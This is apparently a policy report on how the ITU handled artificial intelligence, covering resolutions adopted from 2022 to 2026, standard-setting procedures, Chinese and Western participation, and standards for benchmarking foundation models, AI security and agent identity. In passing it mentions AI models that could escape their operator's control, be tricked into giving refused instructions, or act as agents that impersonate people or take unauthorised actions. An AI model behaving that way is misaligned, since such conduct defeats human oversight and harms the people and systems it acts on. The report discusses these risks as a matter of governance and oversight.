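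MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that the negotiations took more than ten days and twelve formal sessions. Under the resolution, the ITU's development sector is to provide technical assistance and training, mainly for developing countries. African governments had sought similar help in Bucharest. The resolution was adopted at the same kind of conference that had failed to agree on any AI resolution in 2022.

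The title changed much as it had in New Delhi. "AI for Development" could cover crop forecasts, medical diagnosis or schooling, whereas "AI Technologies in Telecommunication Development" ties the subject to networks. Titles are weak evidence of content, and only registered ITU users can read the two drafts. But delegates negotiated for twelve sessions, which is a lot for a text about training and suggests that they disagreed about more than the budget.

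### Why did "safety" disappear?

The published texts show which words were added and which were deleted, but not who demanded the deletion in New Delhi or what the Asia-Pacific sponsors received for accepting it.

The best-supported explanation is that Western governments wanted to limit the ITU's mandate. Telefónica describes this division at the assembly, and the record from Bucharest supports it. Canada, the United States and the European governments asked for the same limits there in 2022, two years before anyone proposed an ITU resolution on AI safety. The new title in Baku also fits this explanation. The sponsors there were asking for development aid, so a government that feared only safety standards would have had little reason to narrow the title.

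But this doesn't fully explain the outcome in New Delhi. The Asia-Pacific draft was already confined to telecommunications, so even on the narrow Western view the ITU could have taken on most of it. For example, a standard for testing whether an AI system might bring down a phone network clearly falls within the ITU's remit.

Australia, Canada and the United States may have gone further to avoid duplication. Their joint draft cited the joint AI work of ISO and IEC, and they may have wanted definitions of AI safety to come from there. They may also have worried that other governments could cite an official ITU-T definition of "AI safety", agreed for networks, in discussions of AI in general. Both reasons are plausible, but the draft's statement of reasons mentions only that the new resolution would complement Resolution 214.

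Simple dislike of the word "safety" is a less likely explanation. All three drafts cite the General Assembly's resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The same New Delhi assembly also passed a resolution on the metaverse (shared virtual worlds). According to the Internet Society's summary, that resolution calls for standards work to proceed with "safety, security, and trust" in mind. However, all six regions had submitted proposals on the metaverse, so the sponsors of safety language there faced no rival draft that left it out.

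The sponsors' motives are even harder to determine. Only about half of the region's governments had endorsed the draft on the record, which weakened any claim to speak for the whole region. The sponsors may also have cared more about giving AI a permanent place in ITU-T's work than about the word "safety". If so, they got most of what they wanted in Resolution 101, after getting nothing at the previous assembly.

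No government proposed standards for frontier risk in New Delhi, so the ITU did not turn any down. If the Asia-Pacific draft had passed unchanged, study groups would have had to define AI safety and write tests for it. Some of their methods for resisting adversarial attacks might have been useful for general-purpose models, but the groups would still have had no instruction to find out whether a model could help build a weapon or escape its operator's control.

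## What did governments decide about AI at Doha in 2026?

At the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, governments agreed that the ITU should advance AI standards, particularly for security and interoperability (the ability of different makers' systems to work together). The ITU has not made the full text public, so it is unclear whether or how governments changed Resolution 214, the 2022 resolution behind the ITU's AI programme.

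Governments had six proposals to revise it. Five were reportedly modest, but the sixth, from the United States, would have barred the ITU from supporting AI governance, regulation or ethics.

### Six proposals to revise Resolution 214

Governments submitted 287 documents to the conference. A week before it opened, Anthony Rutkowski, principal of Netmagic Associates, identified the six on Resolution 214 in a commentary for CircleID. The table compares them with what the same governments had previously wanted from the ITU.

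| Sponsor in 2026 | Filed as | Earlier position on AI at the ITU |
|---|---|---|
| African group | Regional text | In 2022, asked for a toolkit, impact studies and mechanisms to mitigate risks |
| European group | Regional text | In 2022, wanted AI work kept within the ITU's mandate |
| Arab States | Regional text | No joint AI text in 2022 or 2024, though Egypt, Tunisia and Kuwait co-sponsored the 2025 draft on AI for development |
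| China, India and Viet Nam | Joint text | China and India helped to draft the 2024 Asia-Pacific proposal on AI safety |
| Australia | National text | In 2024, co-sponsored the rival draft without safety language |
| United States | National text | In 2022 and 2024, wanted AI work confined to telecommunications |

Rutkowski calls every proposal except the American one "modest". If he is right, none of those five would have given the ITU a new kind of work, such as testing the most capable models. But a modest proposal could still include language on safety or risk. Governments fought over single words in New Delhi, and an amendment that added "safety" to Resolution 214 would look minor.

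The regional groups had treated AI as one subject among many. At their meeting in Geneva on 30 April, ATU (2026) reported that its members were considering about 65 proposals and named AI as a key priority, along with cybersecurity and the disputed telecommunication treaty. Europe was further behind. *European Preparations for PP-26* (Mattsson and von der Emden, 2026), presented at the same meeting, listed AI as still under discussion. The Europeans had by then agreed on only three common proposals, each to leave an existing resolution unchanged. By November, the African text on AI was the 41st addendum to that group's main document, and the European text was the 42nd addendum to Europe's.

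In 2024 the Asia-Pacific region asked as a bloc for AI safety standards, but Rutkowski's list includes no text from the bloc in 2026. Australia filed one proposal, and China, India and Viet Nam filed another. South Korea, whose expert had led the drafting in 2024, sponsored neither. The region had already been divided in New Delhi. Any safety language in the Chinese, Indian and Vietnamese proposal therefore had the backing of three governments, compared with 20 for the 2024 draft.

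### What the United States asked for

The American proposal appeared on 25 October, fifteen days before the conference opened. It is Addendum 10 in a series of 14. The ITU's register of conference documents describes the other 13 in a few words, such as "MOD to Resolution 102", but lists Addendum 10 only by number, with no indication that it concerns AI.

According to Rutkowski, the proposal would have made three changes:

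- replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"
- remove references to shared concerns
- prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics

Rutkowski opposes the proposal (his article is about "maintaining" the resolution), so his summary may make the text sound harsher than its actual wording.

The United States probably wanted "superintelligence" as a new name for the same technology. President Trump said in a speech in July 2025 that he disliked the word "artificial" and that the name should change. The choice is still odd, because "superintelligence" usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Under that definition, the amended resolution would no longer cover the software that operators use to predict cable faults, a kind of work the United States had supported at two previous conferences.

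Even changing only the name would have caused problems. The New Delhi, Baku and UN General Assembly resolutions all use the term "artificial intelligence", so study groups would have had to work out whether the ITU's highest conference meant the same thing. If anyone had taken the new term literally, the ITU would have had a resolution about the most dangerous kind of AI that forbade it to help govern that AI.

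The meaning of "shared concerns" is less clear. The United States was most likely trying to delete the references in Resolution 214's preamble to the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, the UN summit on the information society and an ITU resolution on the digital divide. It can't have been trying to delete mentions of risk, safety or security, because the resolution contains none. Deleting these references would not have changed the ITU's tasks, but developing countries cite such clauses when they ask for help.

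The prohibition matters most. It would have stopped some of the work described in the ITU secretariat's March 2026 report, including a training course on AI governance and support for a UN dialogue on the same subject. It would still have allowed the use of machine learning to run a network.

Standards fall between technical work and regulation. A method for an AI agent to prove its identity is a technical matter, but a government may later write it into law, and the ITU has then arguably supported regulation. A delegate who disliked a draft standard could have cited the ban on supporting regulation to stop it.

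On frontier risk, the ban would have mostly affected future work, since the ITU has no standards on models' dangerous capabilities. It would have been much harder to argue that large AI models are a proper subject for the ITU, because the main reason to test a model for dangerous capabilities is to decide what its developer may do with it. Governments could still have regulated AI at home or negotiated about it elsewhere.

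### The American reasons

*Proposals for the Work of the Conference* (2026), which the United States filed in March, provides part of the explanation. It opposed any change to the ITU's Constitution or Convention and argued that governments could change the organisation's policies more efficiently by revising resolutions. An amendment to Resolution 214 follows that advice. The document also refers to "the important work of the Union", which doesn't suggest that the United States wanted to cripple the ITU. It doesn't mention AI, so it explains the choice of method but not the aim.

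The aim fits wider American policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) lists the ITU among international bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks or development strategies. It says too many of these efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or been influenced by Chinese companies that want to shape standards for surveillance. It tells the State and Commerce departments to push for approaches that favour innovation.

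The voting rules give the United States a further reason to keep AI off the agenda. As in Dubai, it can be outvoted, and the majority on AI governance could consist of governments whose companies build no leading models.

The 2026 proposal named the forbidden subjects, but it was not a sudden change of direction. Earlier drafts, by Canada and the United States in 2022 and by Australia, Canada and the United States in 2024, had described permitted work and left its limits open to argument.

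It also had fewer friends. Australia filed its own proposal this time, and Canada's name is not on any of the six.

The United States may not have expected to get everything it asked for. The conference works by consensus, so if delegates could not agree on a revision, the 2022 text would stay in force, and that text was already close to the American draft of the time. An extreme opening demand therefore carried little risk, and American negotiators could have offered to drop the ban if others dropped their additions. This is speculation, but it would have been a sensible strategy.

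### The case against the proposal

Rutkowski defends Resolution 214 as a global consensus on what the ITU was doing about AI, what governments expected and what worried them. He traces it to the North American and European drafts. His account omits the African group, which didn't get the risk mechanisms it wanted in 2022 but did get training and advice. A ban on governance work could also have taken away some of that training, which seems a better objection to the ban than the loss of the consensus itself.

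Another of Rutkowski's points partly helps the American side. He recalls that in 2022 people working on AI looked mainly to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for shared guidance. If governments do their serious work on AI governance there, they would lose little by dropping the subject at the ITU. But this is true only for OECD members, which are mostly wealthy countries, and most African governments have a vote only at the ITU.

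Banning "governance" also creates a practical problem, because much of what telecommunications regulators do is governance, and they make up a large part of the ITU's audience. A regulator in a small country might reasonably ask the ITU whether to let an operator hand control of its emergency-call system to an AI agent. Under a strict ban, the ITU's staff could explain how the agent worked but might have to refuse to say what rules other countries apply.

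### What the conference agreed

The conference ended on 27 November. CircleID, drawing on the ITU's closing announcement, lists AI standards for security and interoperability among the priorities. It also lists technical expertise in developing countries, cheaper internet access and better communications for disaster response. The expertise probably includes AI skills, though it may cover much else.

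Other reports add little. Gibson writes that governments reached consensus on AI, resilience, connectivity and space communications, and that the outcomes determine the ITU's work programmes. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) highlights the ITU's first resolution on lunar exploration. None of these reports mentions frontier risk.

The reports don't mention a ban on governance work or a switch to the term "super intelligence". This is some evidence that the American proposal failed in its original form, because a UN agency that stopped saying "artificial intelligence" would have made news. It is weaker evidence that the ban failed, because the reports rely heavily on the ITU's own announcement, and the ITU had little reason to advertise a limit on its work.

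The provisional Final Acts would show what governments decided, but the ITU has not yet opened them to the public. Three outcomes are possible. Governments may have revised Resolution 214 along the lines of the modest proposals. They may have accepted part of the American text, for example a clause that keeps the ITU out of regulation without an outright ban. Or they may have failed to agree and left the 2022 resolution as it was. The last outcome would still be consistent with the announcement, because the conference also adopts the ITU's strategic plan, and the AI priorities could come from that plan.

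### Whose proposal does the outcome resemble?

Judging by the public summary, the outcome looks most like the modest proposals. Their sponsors were the African, Arab and European groups, which have about 111 members between them, and Australia, China, India and Viet Nam, which bring the total to about 115. A resolution needed at most 90 votes in Doha. Not every member endorses its group's text, and the five proposals may have conflicted with each other, but the United States could not have passed its own text if their sponsors had voted against it.

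The United States didn't need to win a vote to have some influence, given the ITU's preference for consensus and the size of the American contribution. An American delegation could have accepted the priorities that emerged, security and interoperability, in 2022 or 2024, and both would fit easily within telecommunications. So the result may be close to what the United States had wanted all along, even if it is far from what Washington asked for in October.

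The emphasis on expertise is probably a success for African and Arab governments, which have asked for training at successive conferences. Supporters of AI safety standards gained less. If the revised Resolution 214 contains the word "security", it would be a new addition and would give the work on AI agents and deepfakes firmer backing from the ITU's highest conference. But the New Delhi resolution already lists security as a subject for study groups, so the addition would raise the status of that work more than it changed its content.

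The Secretary-General's next annual report on AI should provide more evidence. If it still includes the governance course and the support for the UN dialogue, either the ban did not pass or the ITU has interpreted it narrowly.

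## How does a study group make a standard, and who takes part?

Governments can pass a resolution telling ITU-T to work on AI, but its study groups decide what the standards say. The ITU approved 381 new and revised Recommendations and related texts between July 2024 and May 2025, far more than any conference could debate (ITU, 2025).

### One AI standard from start to finish

Recommendation F.748.44 is a standard for benchmarking foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and a benchmark is a set of tests for comparing models.

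A study group can approve only standards that fall under one of its Questions. For a new Question, the ITU (2024) requires consensus in the group and normally expects at least four members to commit to the work, for instance by supplying an editor. ITU-T's advisory group then checks that the Question fits the study group's mandate. If the Question has policy or regulatory implications, governments also have two months to respond, and at least 70 per cent of the replies must be favourable. F.748.44 needed no new Question because Study Group 16, which worked on multimedia, already had one on AI.

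On 1 April 2024, China Telecom and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology filed a written contribution, *Proposed new work item on Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024). A work item is an entry in a study group's programme for one planned standard. The study group met in Rennes from 15 to 26 April, and by 25 April it had an editor's first draft, ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024). It also told Study Group 13, which works on future networks, that the project had begun.

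The ITU work programme lists four editors for the project. According to its early summary, one reason for testing the models was to understand their potential risks to society. The summary of the finished standard doesn't mention those risks.

Study Group 16 then merged with another group to form Study Group 21, which took over the draft. On 24 January 2025 the new group gave its "consent", meaning it agreed that the text was ready for the approval process. The text was approved on 16 March, according to the ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025). The entry has the status code "A", which the ITU's *About AAP* defines as approved in the form shown during the final comment period. The ITU has a separate code for texts with corrected typing errors, so apparently no member asked for even a small correction.

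The whole process took less than a year. ITU standards typically take about two years, according to *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023).

### Two routes to approval

ITU-T approved F.748.44 through the alternative approval process, which it uses for most technical texts. It uses the traditional process for texts with policy or regulatory implications, or when members doubt that the subject is within the ITU's scope. Both processes give a standard the same status.

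| | Traditional process | Alternative process |
|---|---|---|
| Who can respond to the consultation | Member States | Member States and Sector Members |
| Notice or comment period | At least three months' notice of the deciding meeting | Four weeks |
| Result of the consultation | The draft goes to the meeting if at least 70 per cent of replies support this, or if nobody replies | The draft becomes a standard if nobody comments, except on typing errors |
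| If there are substantive comments | The meeting considers them | Experts revise the text, which goes to a three-week review or a meeting; comments in the review also send it to a meeting |
| Final test at a meeting | No Member State present opposes | At most one Member State present opposes |
| Governments needed to block at the meeting | One | Two |

The details of the alternative process come from a draft of the current rules in ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023). ITU (2024) says the final edition did not change the process.

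The 70 per cent rule in the traditional process counts only explicit replies. If ten governments reply and seven say yes, the draft goes forward even though 184 have said nothing. The later meeting is the greater obstacle, because one government that attends and opposes the draft can stop it, however many others are in favour. A government with milder doubts can abstain, attach a reservation, or ask for four more weeks to decide.

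In the alternative process, the study group must first try for unanimity among governments and companies. If that fails, each government consults its companies at the meeting, and the draft passes unless at least two governments oppose it. A company can therefore slow a draft with a comment but cannot block it without opposition from governments.

A single government may still be able to stop a draft on the alternative route by having it moved to the traditional one. Before the final comment period, the move needs a seconder and normally consensus. Later, if comments have brought the draft to a meeting, one Member State can declare that the text has, or may have, policy or regulatory implications. The draft must then either change route or go through another round of comments. This provision appears in a clause about late changes to a text, so a chair might apply it only to those changes.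 If it applies more broadly, any government can veto a draft alone, provided someone comments in time.

These rules probably make it harder to set standards for frontier risk than for model performance. A standard on which dangerous capabilities developers should test for, and what they should do about the results, would have obvious policy implications. It would therefore belong on the traditional route, where the United States or China could block it alone. A benchmark that only compares models can be approved in four weeks if nobody objects.

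### Why contributions matter more than votes

F.748.44 became a standard without a vote or a formal consultation of governments. China Telecom and the ministry needed a good enough text and no determined opponents. To object, someone would have had to notice the draft, read it, write a comment and perhaps send a person to a meeting.

The people who do this work have several advantages. Editors choose the wording that everyone else reacts to. A rapporteur, the expert who leads work on a Question, compiles the comments on a draft. After consulting the ITU's staff, the study group's chair decides whether a disputed text goes to a meeting or back to the experts. Members can ask for late changes only if these follow from a written comment, a contribution or a note from another group.

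Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications uses the number of contributions and rapporteurs to judge which country is leading on a Question. This is a reasonable measure of who does the drafting, though submitting many minor edits can make a member look more influential than it is. Delimatsis and colleagues report that ITU delegates have observed that companies increasingly write the standards.

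### Who writes the drafts?

Members filed 229 contributions for the Rennes meeting where the F.748.44 project began. The 50 highest-numbered contributions in the ITU register came from the following sources.

| Source | Contributions |
|---|---|
| China | 31 |
| Japan (four of them with a Spanish university) | 7 |
| South Korea | 7 |
| Germany | 2 |
| Russia | 1 |
| Mozambique | 1 |
| World Health Organization | 1 |

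China Telecom signed 20 of the 50 contributions, alone or with others. At least one of the three big state-owned operators (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom) signed 28 of the 31 Chinese contributions. All 11 contributions on the AI Question were Chinese, and no American company signed any of the 50. These are late filings for one meeting of one group, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in ITU-T.

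Huawei signed only one of these papers and ZTE two, but a Huawei engineer, Noah Luo, chaired the study group (ITU, 2024). Delimatsis and colleagues say that Huawei has made some 2,000 proposals for new standards across all study groups, on subjects including 5G, cybersecurity and AI, and that China is known for sending the largest delegation.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, connects this work with government policy. It runs the secretariat of the industry ministry's AI standards committee, according to SESEC's *ETSI Meets China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology*. By 2025 that committee had issued over 40 domestic standards and helped develop 55 international ones. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that the academy also leads work to turn F.748.44 into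 a working test system. In September 2025 it co-signed a proposal for the "strategic realignment" of Study Group 21.

Study group chairs come from a wider range of countries than contributions do. In October 2021, Chinese organisations (Huawei and the academy) chaired two of the 11 study groups and Japan chaired another two, according to SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China. The other seven chairs came from seven different countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. For 2025 to 2028, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists chairs from the United States, Egypt, France, Mexico, India and South Korea for six of the ten groups. Arnaud Taddei of the American company Broadcom chairs Study Group 17, which covers security.

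Some Chinese developers of advanced models take part in the drafting. Alibaba and Baidu co-wrote one of the 50 Rennes papers, and Ant Group co-wrote another. ITU's *Framework for the foundation model platform*, a draft standard on systems for building and running such models, has eight supporters, all Chinese, including Baidu and Huawei. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not listed as co-authors or supporters. They may still be members, since a company can pay its fee and contribute nothing. SESEC found that the United States had more ITU members than any other country in 2021, with China second, so American organisations have not simply left.

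American technology companies are more visible at the AI for Good summit. In July 2026 the ITU launched a commission there that cannot make rules, with members including executives from Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, as well as ZTE. Stokel-Walker found Chinese companies and institutions prominent in the summit's standards sessions. The ITU also launched two focus groups at the summit. Focus groups are temporary, open to non-members, and prepare material for later standards. The group on embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines, has Chinese leaders. The group on verifying the identity of AI agents has broader support, including from Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the governments of France and South Korea.

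### The facial-recognition standard that failed

The best-known dispute over Chinese proposals began in autumn 2017, before it attracted any press attention, when Study Group 16 received a proposal for a standard on face recognition systems. By 24 November the ITU had registered a work item called *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). The editors were still revising the text in October 2019.

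That December the Financial Times, in *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*, used leaked documents to report that ZTE, China Telecom and the camera maker Dahua were among the companies proposing ITU surveillance standards. The proposals included standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles.

China Telecom's draft covered uses by public and private bodies, including confirming a suspect's identity, checking identity cards, finding fugitives, recording employees' attendance and tracking people's movements. Delimatsis and colleagues report that the draft contained no safeguards for privacy or personal data. The European Commission argued that nobody could implement it within the European Union, and that it might affect transfers of Europeans' data to countries that adopted it.

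China had proposed the alternative process. The Commission, with support from the United States, Canada and Australia, argued that a text with such clear policy implications belonged on the traditional route. According to the ITU record, the draft changed route in March 2020 and the group confirmed the change in June. Romania later argued that the group should settle ethical limits before it standardised the technology.

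China Telecom tried again at a meeting in December 2020, which one of its employees chaired. Twenty EU governments opposed the draft, as did the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, Australia and Japan. Opposition from 25 governments would have defeated the draft at a meeting under either approval route, but the switch between them had ensured that it couldn't become a standard just because nobody objected. The study group agreed in April 2021 to stop work on the draft.

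Western governments stopped the most sensitive text, but other surveillance standards passed. The ITU approved *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (2019) on 29 November 2019, two days before the Financial Times published its report. In December 2022 it published *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022), which grades cameras by their ability to analyse what they film. The study Question behind this work, ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services*, lists 14 major standards that were in force when the group adopted the Question. A draft on recognising vehicles is still under study, on the alternative route.

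The effect of these standards in Africa, the Middle East and Asia is much less clear. The Financial Times says that developing countries there commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. It quotes Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, who says African states tend to follow China and the ITU because they lack the resources to write their own standards. Delimatsis and colleagues report that Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua and ZTE supply AI surveillance technology in 63 countries, and that Chinese companies have supplied surveillance infrastructure to countries including Angola, South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe.

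Those figures count exports, and a government can buy cameras without any ITU standard. No country can have adopted an ITU facial-recognition standard, because there never was one. An approved standard could still help a supplier if a public tender required it, but the figures don't show how often this happens.

### "New IP"

The other major dispute concerned the Internet Protocol, the rules computers use to address and forward data. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open engineering body, maintains these rules. In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and the Chinese industry ministry asked ITU-T's advisory group to begin long-term work on a replacement they called "New IP".

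Huawei argued that existing protocols couldn't meet the needs of future applications such as holographic calls, the industrial internet and self-driving vehicles. An ITU focus group had been studying the networks of 2030 since 2018. Its chair was Richard Li, a Huawei scientist, according to *New Internet Protocol*, an analysis by India's IDSA. So Huawei helped to lead the study of future needs while promoting its own proposal for meeting them.

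Opponents questioned the need for New IP and the choice of venue. The Internet Society (2020) warned that a new protocol system would probably produce several networks that couldn't work together, which would defeat one of the proposal's aims. It suggested that the focus group finish its work first and that existing standards bodies examine the results. European governments preferred the Task Force because companies, academics and civil society can all take part. They also feared that networks controlled by established operators would break up the global internet.

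In July 2020, the sponsors renamed "New IP" "Future Vertical Communication Networks" (Badran 2022, *Internet Evolution Approaches*). In December, Huawei and the Chinese operators submitted a paper on the "fundamental differences" between the two. ETNO, the association of European telecommunications operators, treated them as the same proposal and rejected it.

The deciding debate took place in Study Group 13. About 100 Chinese participants joined an online meeting on 11 December 2020, and Burundi spoke in favour on behalf of ten African countries. All EU members, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan were opposed. The group found no consensus at its next plenary and ended the discussion.

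New IP failed earlier in the process than the facial-recognition draft. Its sponsors wanted new Questions for the next study period, so they needed consensus before the main work could begin. For the facial-recognition draft, China Telecom had already secured a work item and spent years on drafts before other governments organised against it. In both cases, a large Chinese presence got the proposal considered but couldn't overcome open opposition from governments.

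### Did China capture the venue, or did Western companies leave it?

The claim of capture rests on coordination between the Chinese state and Chinese companies. China's industry ministry co-signs proposals with state-owned operators, and its research institute organises AI standards at home and promotes them abroad. Delimatsis and colleagues argue that such a system works well in international standards bodies because its members can present a common position. The US Congress took the concern seriously enough to order a study of China's influence on these bodies, *A New “Great Game?”* (Exovera's CIRA, 2022).

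On this view, the proposals' technical form is part of the strategy. A company introduces a draft that looks like routine engineering, and other governments may not notice its political content until the text is nearly finished. The facial-recognition draft fits this account well, since it had been on the work programme for more than two years before it changed route.

In a brochure on its ITU work, China (2026) describes its role differently, citing its participation in all three sectors and its donations for training in AI and other subjects in developing countries. Both descriptions can be true, because training builds skills and also earns goodwill. Western governments have also long worked with their own companies in standards bodies, so coordination alone doesn't distinguish China.

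The other reading is that Western companies chose to work elsewhere. They do much of their standards work in the Internet Engineering Task Force, in the IEEE, an engineers' association, and in 3GPP, which writes mobile-network standards. American AI developers also have little commercial reason to attend Study Group 21, because customers can use a chatbot whether or not it meets an ITU standard. According to Stokel-Walker, Taddei complained at the 2026 summit that Western executives have forgotten what the ITU is, while the Chinese have planned and organised their participation.

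Western absence explains the AI standards better than Chinese control of the process does. When Western governments took part in large numbers in 2020, they stopped both the New IP and facial recognition proposals, even though the chairs were Chinese and China's delegations were much larger. The AI standard F.748.44 met no comparable resistance. Any Sector Member, including an American AI company if it had joined, could have forced the experts to revisit the text by sending a substantive comment during the four weeks before approval.

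## What do the ITU's AI standards require, and do they cover frontier risks?

Recommendation F.748.44 applies to foundation models, the kind of AI that creates frontier risk, but it is a standard for measuring their performance, not the harm they could do. The ITU's other AI work mostly deals with narrower problems such as fraud, intrusion and network faults, and much of it is still in draft.

### What F.748.44 tests

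The ITU standard's table of contents lists six things to test: understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. The first four are abilities, and the last two concern how consistently a model performs, for example whether it still answers correctly when someone rewords the question.

The standard also has chapters on test questions, methods and tools. According to ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, an overview of this family of standards, the test has both multiple-choice and "subjective" questions at several levels of difficulty. The standard covers both automated and manual evaluation because software can mark multiple-choice answers, but a summary or an essay usually needs a human judge.

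The standard's table of contents has no heading for pass marks or dangerous capabilities, although a chapter called "Requirements of foundation models" could set minimum scores. The ITU's summary presents the standard as a way to compare models fairly, so that developers can improve them and customers can choose between them. The main harm the standard addresses is someone buying a model that is worse than advertised.

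Checking whether a tester has followed the standard is easier than checking whether a model is good. The standard sets requirements for test questions but apparently doesn't supply one set that everyone must use. Two laboratories could therefore both follow it and give the same model different scores, and no model can fail if there is no pass mark.

The first edition is still in force, and in December 2025 the ITU approved a companion, F.748.77, which describes the whole process of assessing a model. According to *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, an article from the digital governance project CADE, testers first decide what the assessment is for, then prepare the data and equipment, run the tests and analyse the results. They may then publish the results, but apparently don't have to.

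F.748.77 comes somewhat closer to addressing safety. Security is one of its six dimensions, alongside functionality, accuracy, reliability, interactivity and usefulness in practice, and CADE reports that the assessment covers resistance to adversarial inputs. A tester could use the security dimension to check whether a chatbot can be tricked into giving instructions it should refuse. Under the standard, makers of testing tools should also ensure that their tools give consistent results, disclose their metrics and do not favour particular models. An outsider could check all of these by running the tool twice and reading its documentation.

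Related standards use more exact measures. The one for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, includes the word error rate. To calculate it, a tester counts the wrong, missing and added words in a transcript and divides by the number of words spoken. A model that gets two words wrong and drops one in a 50-word sentence has an error rate of 6 per cent. Another project measures how fast a language model produces text and how long a user waits for the first word. These figures are easy to verify and resemble the ITU's long-standing measures of call quality, but they do not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

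The ITU also has a standard for AI agents, F.748.46, which covers requirements and evaluation methods for agents built on large pre-trained models. It dates from March 2025, the same month as F.748.44, and is listed on the AI Standards Hub's catalogue page *ITU-T F.748.38*.

### The shared testing system

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has been working to turn F.748.44 into a shared testing system, and this work became an international initiative at the AI for Good summit in July 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that supporters describe the system as global public infrastructure for AI evaluation.

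The plans were still at an early stage. Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026), a newsletter from a group that tests AI systems, lists evaluation methods, global benchmarks and the balance between evaluation capability and "responsible AI development" among the topics of a workshop at the summit on 8 July. The newsletter describes the workshop as an open, exploratory discussion, so it probably settled little. The ITU had already covered AI testing the previous year, in two chapters of its report *AI Standards for Global Impact*.

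A shared system could get different laboratories to use the same test questions, but it would have to settle who keeps them. If the questions are public, developers can train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores much less informative. Keeping the questions secret avoids this, but developers and governments must then trust whoever holds them. An American company might not want to give a Chinese state institute early access to an unreleased model, and a Chinese company would have similar doubts about an American tester.

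Published scores would still help a government that wants to buy a model but can't afford its own tests. They would put little pressure on developers to make models safer unless the questions covered safety and customers cared about the results.

### Protecting AI systems from attack

Study Group 17's work on AI security has grown quickly. The ITU's *Update of SG17 on agentic AI* (2026) reports that on 9 April the group created a Question on the security of AI and AI agents. By the end of its June meeting, the group had added 71 projects to its work programme, 18 of them under that Question, according to the ITU's summary of the meeting.

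The most important draft is X.2211, on security requirements for AI systems. The group "determined" it in June, meaning the text was ready for consultation with governments under the traditional approval process. It is not yet a standard. The group's next full meeting is in January 2027. Two other drafts at the same stage cover generative AI services and federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data.

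The main harms here are theft, tampering and intrusion. Whether anyone can check compliance will depend on how the rules are worded. An auditor can check compliance with a rule that operators must encrypt their model files or log who opened them, but can do much less with a rule that requires "appropriate" measures.

In June the group also agreed a technical report with guidelines for a security benchmark for foundation models. The report may be more relevant to frontier risk than F.748.44, because a security benchmark could measure how often a model fulfils malicious requests. But the ITU classes technical reports as non-normative, so the report sets no requirements for developers.

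Other new projects cover security evaluation of AI in communications technology, protection of the data in large language models, and weaknesses in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents. Judging by their titles, most of these projects aim to protect the AI system itself. Researchers who test a model for frontier risk also examine what it could do to other people's systems, for example whether it could find and exploit an unknown flaw in a power company's software.

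### Identifying AI agents

When an AI agent orders goods or moves money, the bank or seller that receives the request has to know whose agent it is, whether the customer allowed the transaction and whether that permission is still valid.

The ITU's new focus group on AI agents, which reports to Study Group 17, addresses the risks that agents may impersonate people or organisations and may take unauthorised actions across connected systems (ITU, 2026). ITU's *AI for Good 2026* (2026) argues for urgency partly by claiming that automated traffic now makes up more than half of all internet traffic. That figure presumably includes search-engine crawlers and simple scripts, so it overstates how much of the traffic comes from AI agents.

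The focus group can build on an older ITU standard, X.509, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. A trusted organisation issues the site a digital certificate, a signed statement that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. The browser checks the signature and whether the site holds the key. The ITU's terms of reference for the group suggest studying whether the same approach could work for agents.

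An agent also needs a record of what it may do, which the terms of reference call a "delegation artefact". It might allow an agent to spend up to 200 francs on train tickets until Friday, and a ticket seller could then refuse an order for 5,000 francs. The customer should also be able to revoke the permission early, so the seller needs a way to check whether it still applies.

Some of the suggested work goes beyond identity. Participants could define how an agent normally behaves and flag departures, or try to infer its intentions from a series of actions. Another suggestion covers human oversight, including what should trigger an intervention, what records to keep and who is accountable afterwards. These are only examples of what members might contribute, so the group may never produce some of them.

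The terms of reference exclude AI governance and the protocols that agents use to communicate. Work under these terms can still describe how a person could stop an agent, but it probably cannot recommend that the law require a way to do so.

The ITU scheduled the group's first meeting for November 2026 in Paris. The group cannot adopt standards itself, so there is nothing to comply with yet. If a standard follows, an agent's identity should be fairly easy to verify by checking whether its certificate is valid. Trustworthiness will be much harder to verify, because even months of normal behavior give little indication of what an agent will do in a new situation.

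### Networks and robots

Study Group 13 works on AI in future networks, where the main harm is poor service or an outage. According to the ITU's March 2026 report, the group's subjects include load balancing, service quality and communication between AI agents. The group is also drafting a framework for benchmarking generative AI in telecommunications. An operator can check much of this by comparing dropped calls or delays before and after installing a new system.

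In this field, "risk" usually means that software performs worse over time. RCC's *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026) describes an ITU seminar at the July summit on using benchmarks and monitoring to reduce the risks of model degradation and declining performance. For example, a model that predicts network traffic may work well for a year and then fail because people have changed how they use their phones. Such a failure can be serious if the network carries emergency calls, but it is a different problem from the dangers posed by highly capable models.

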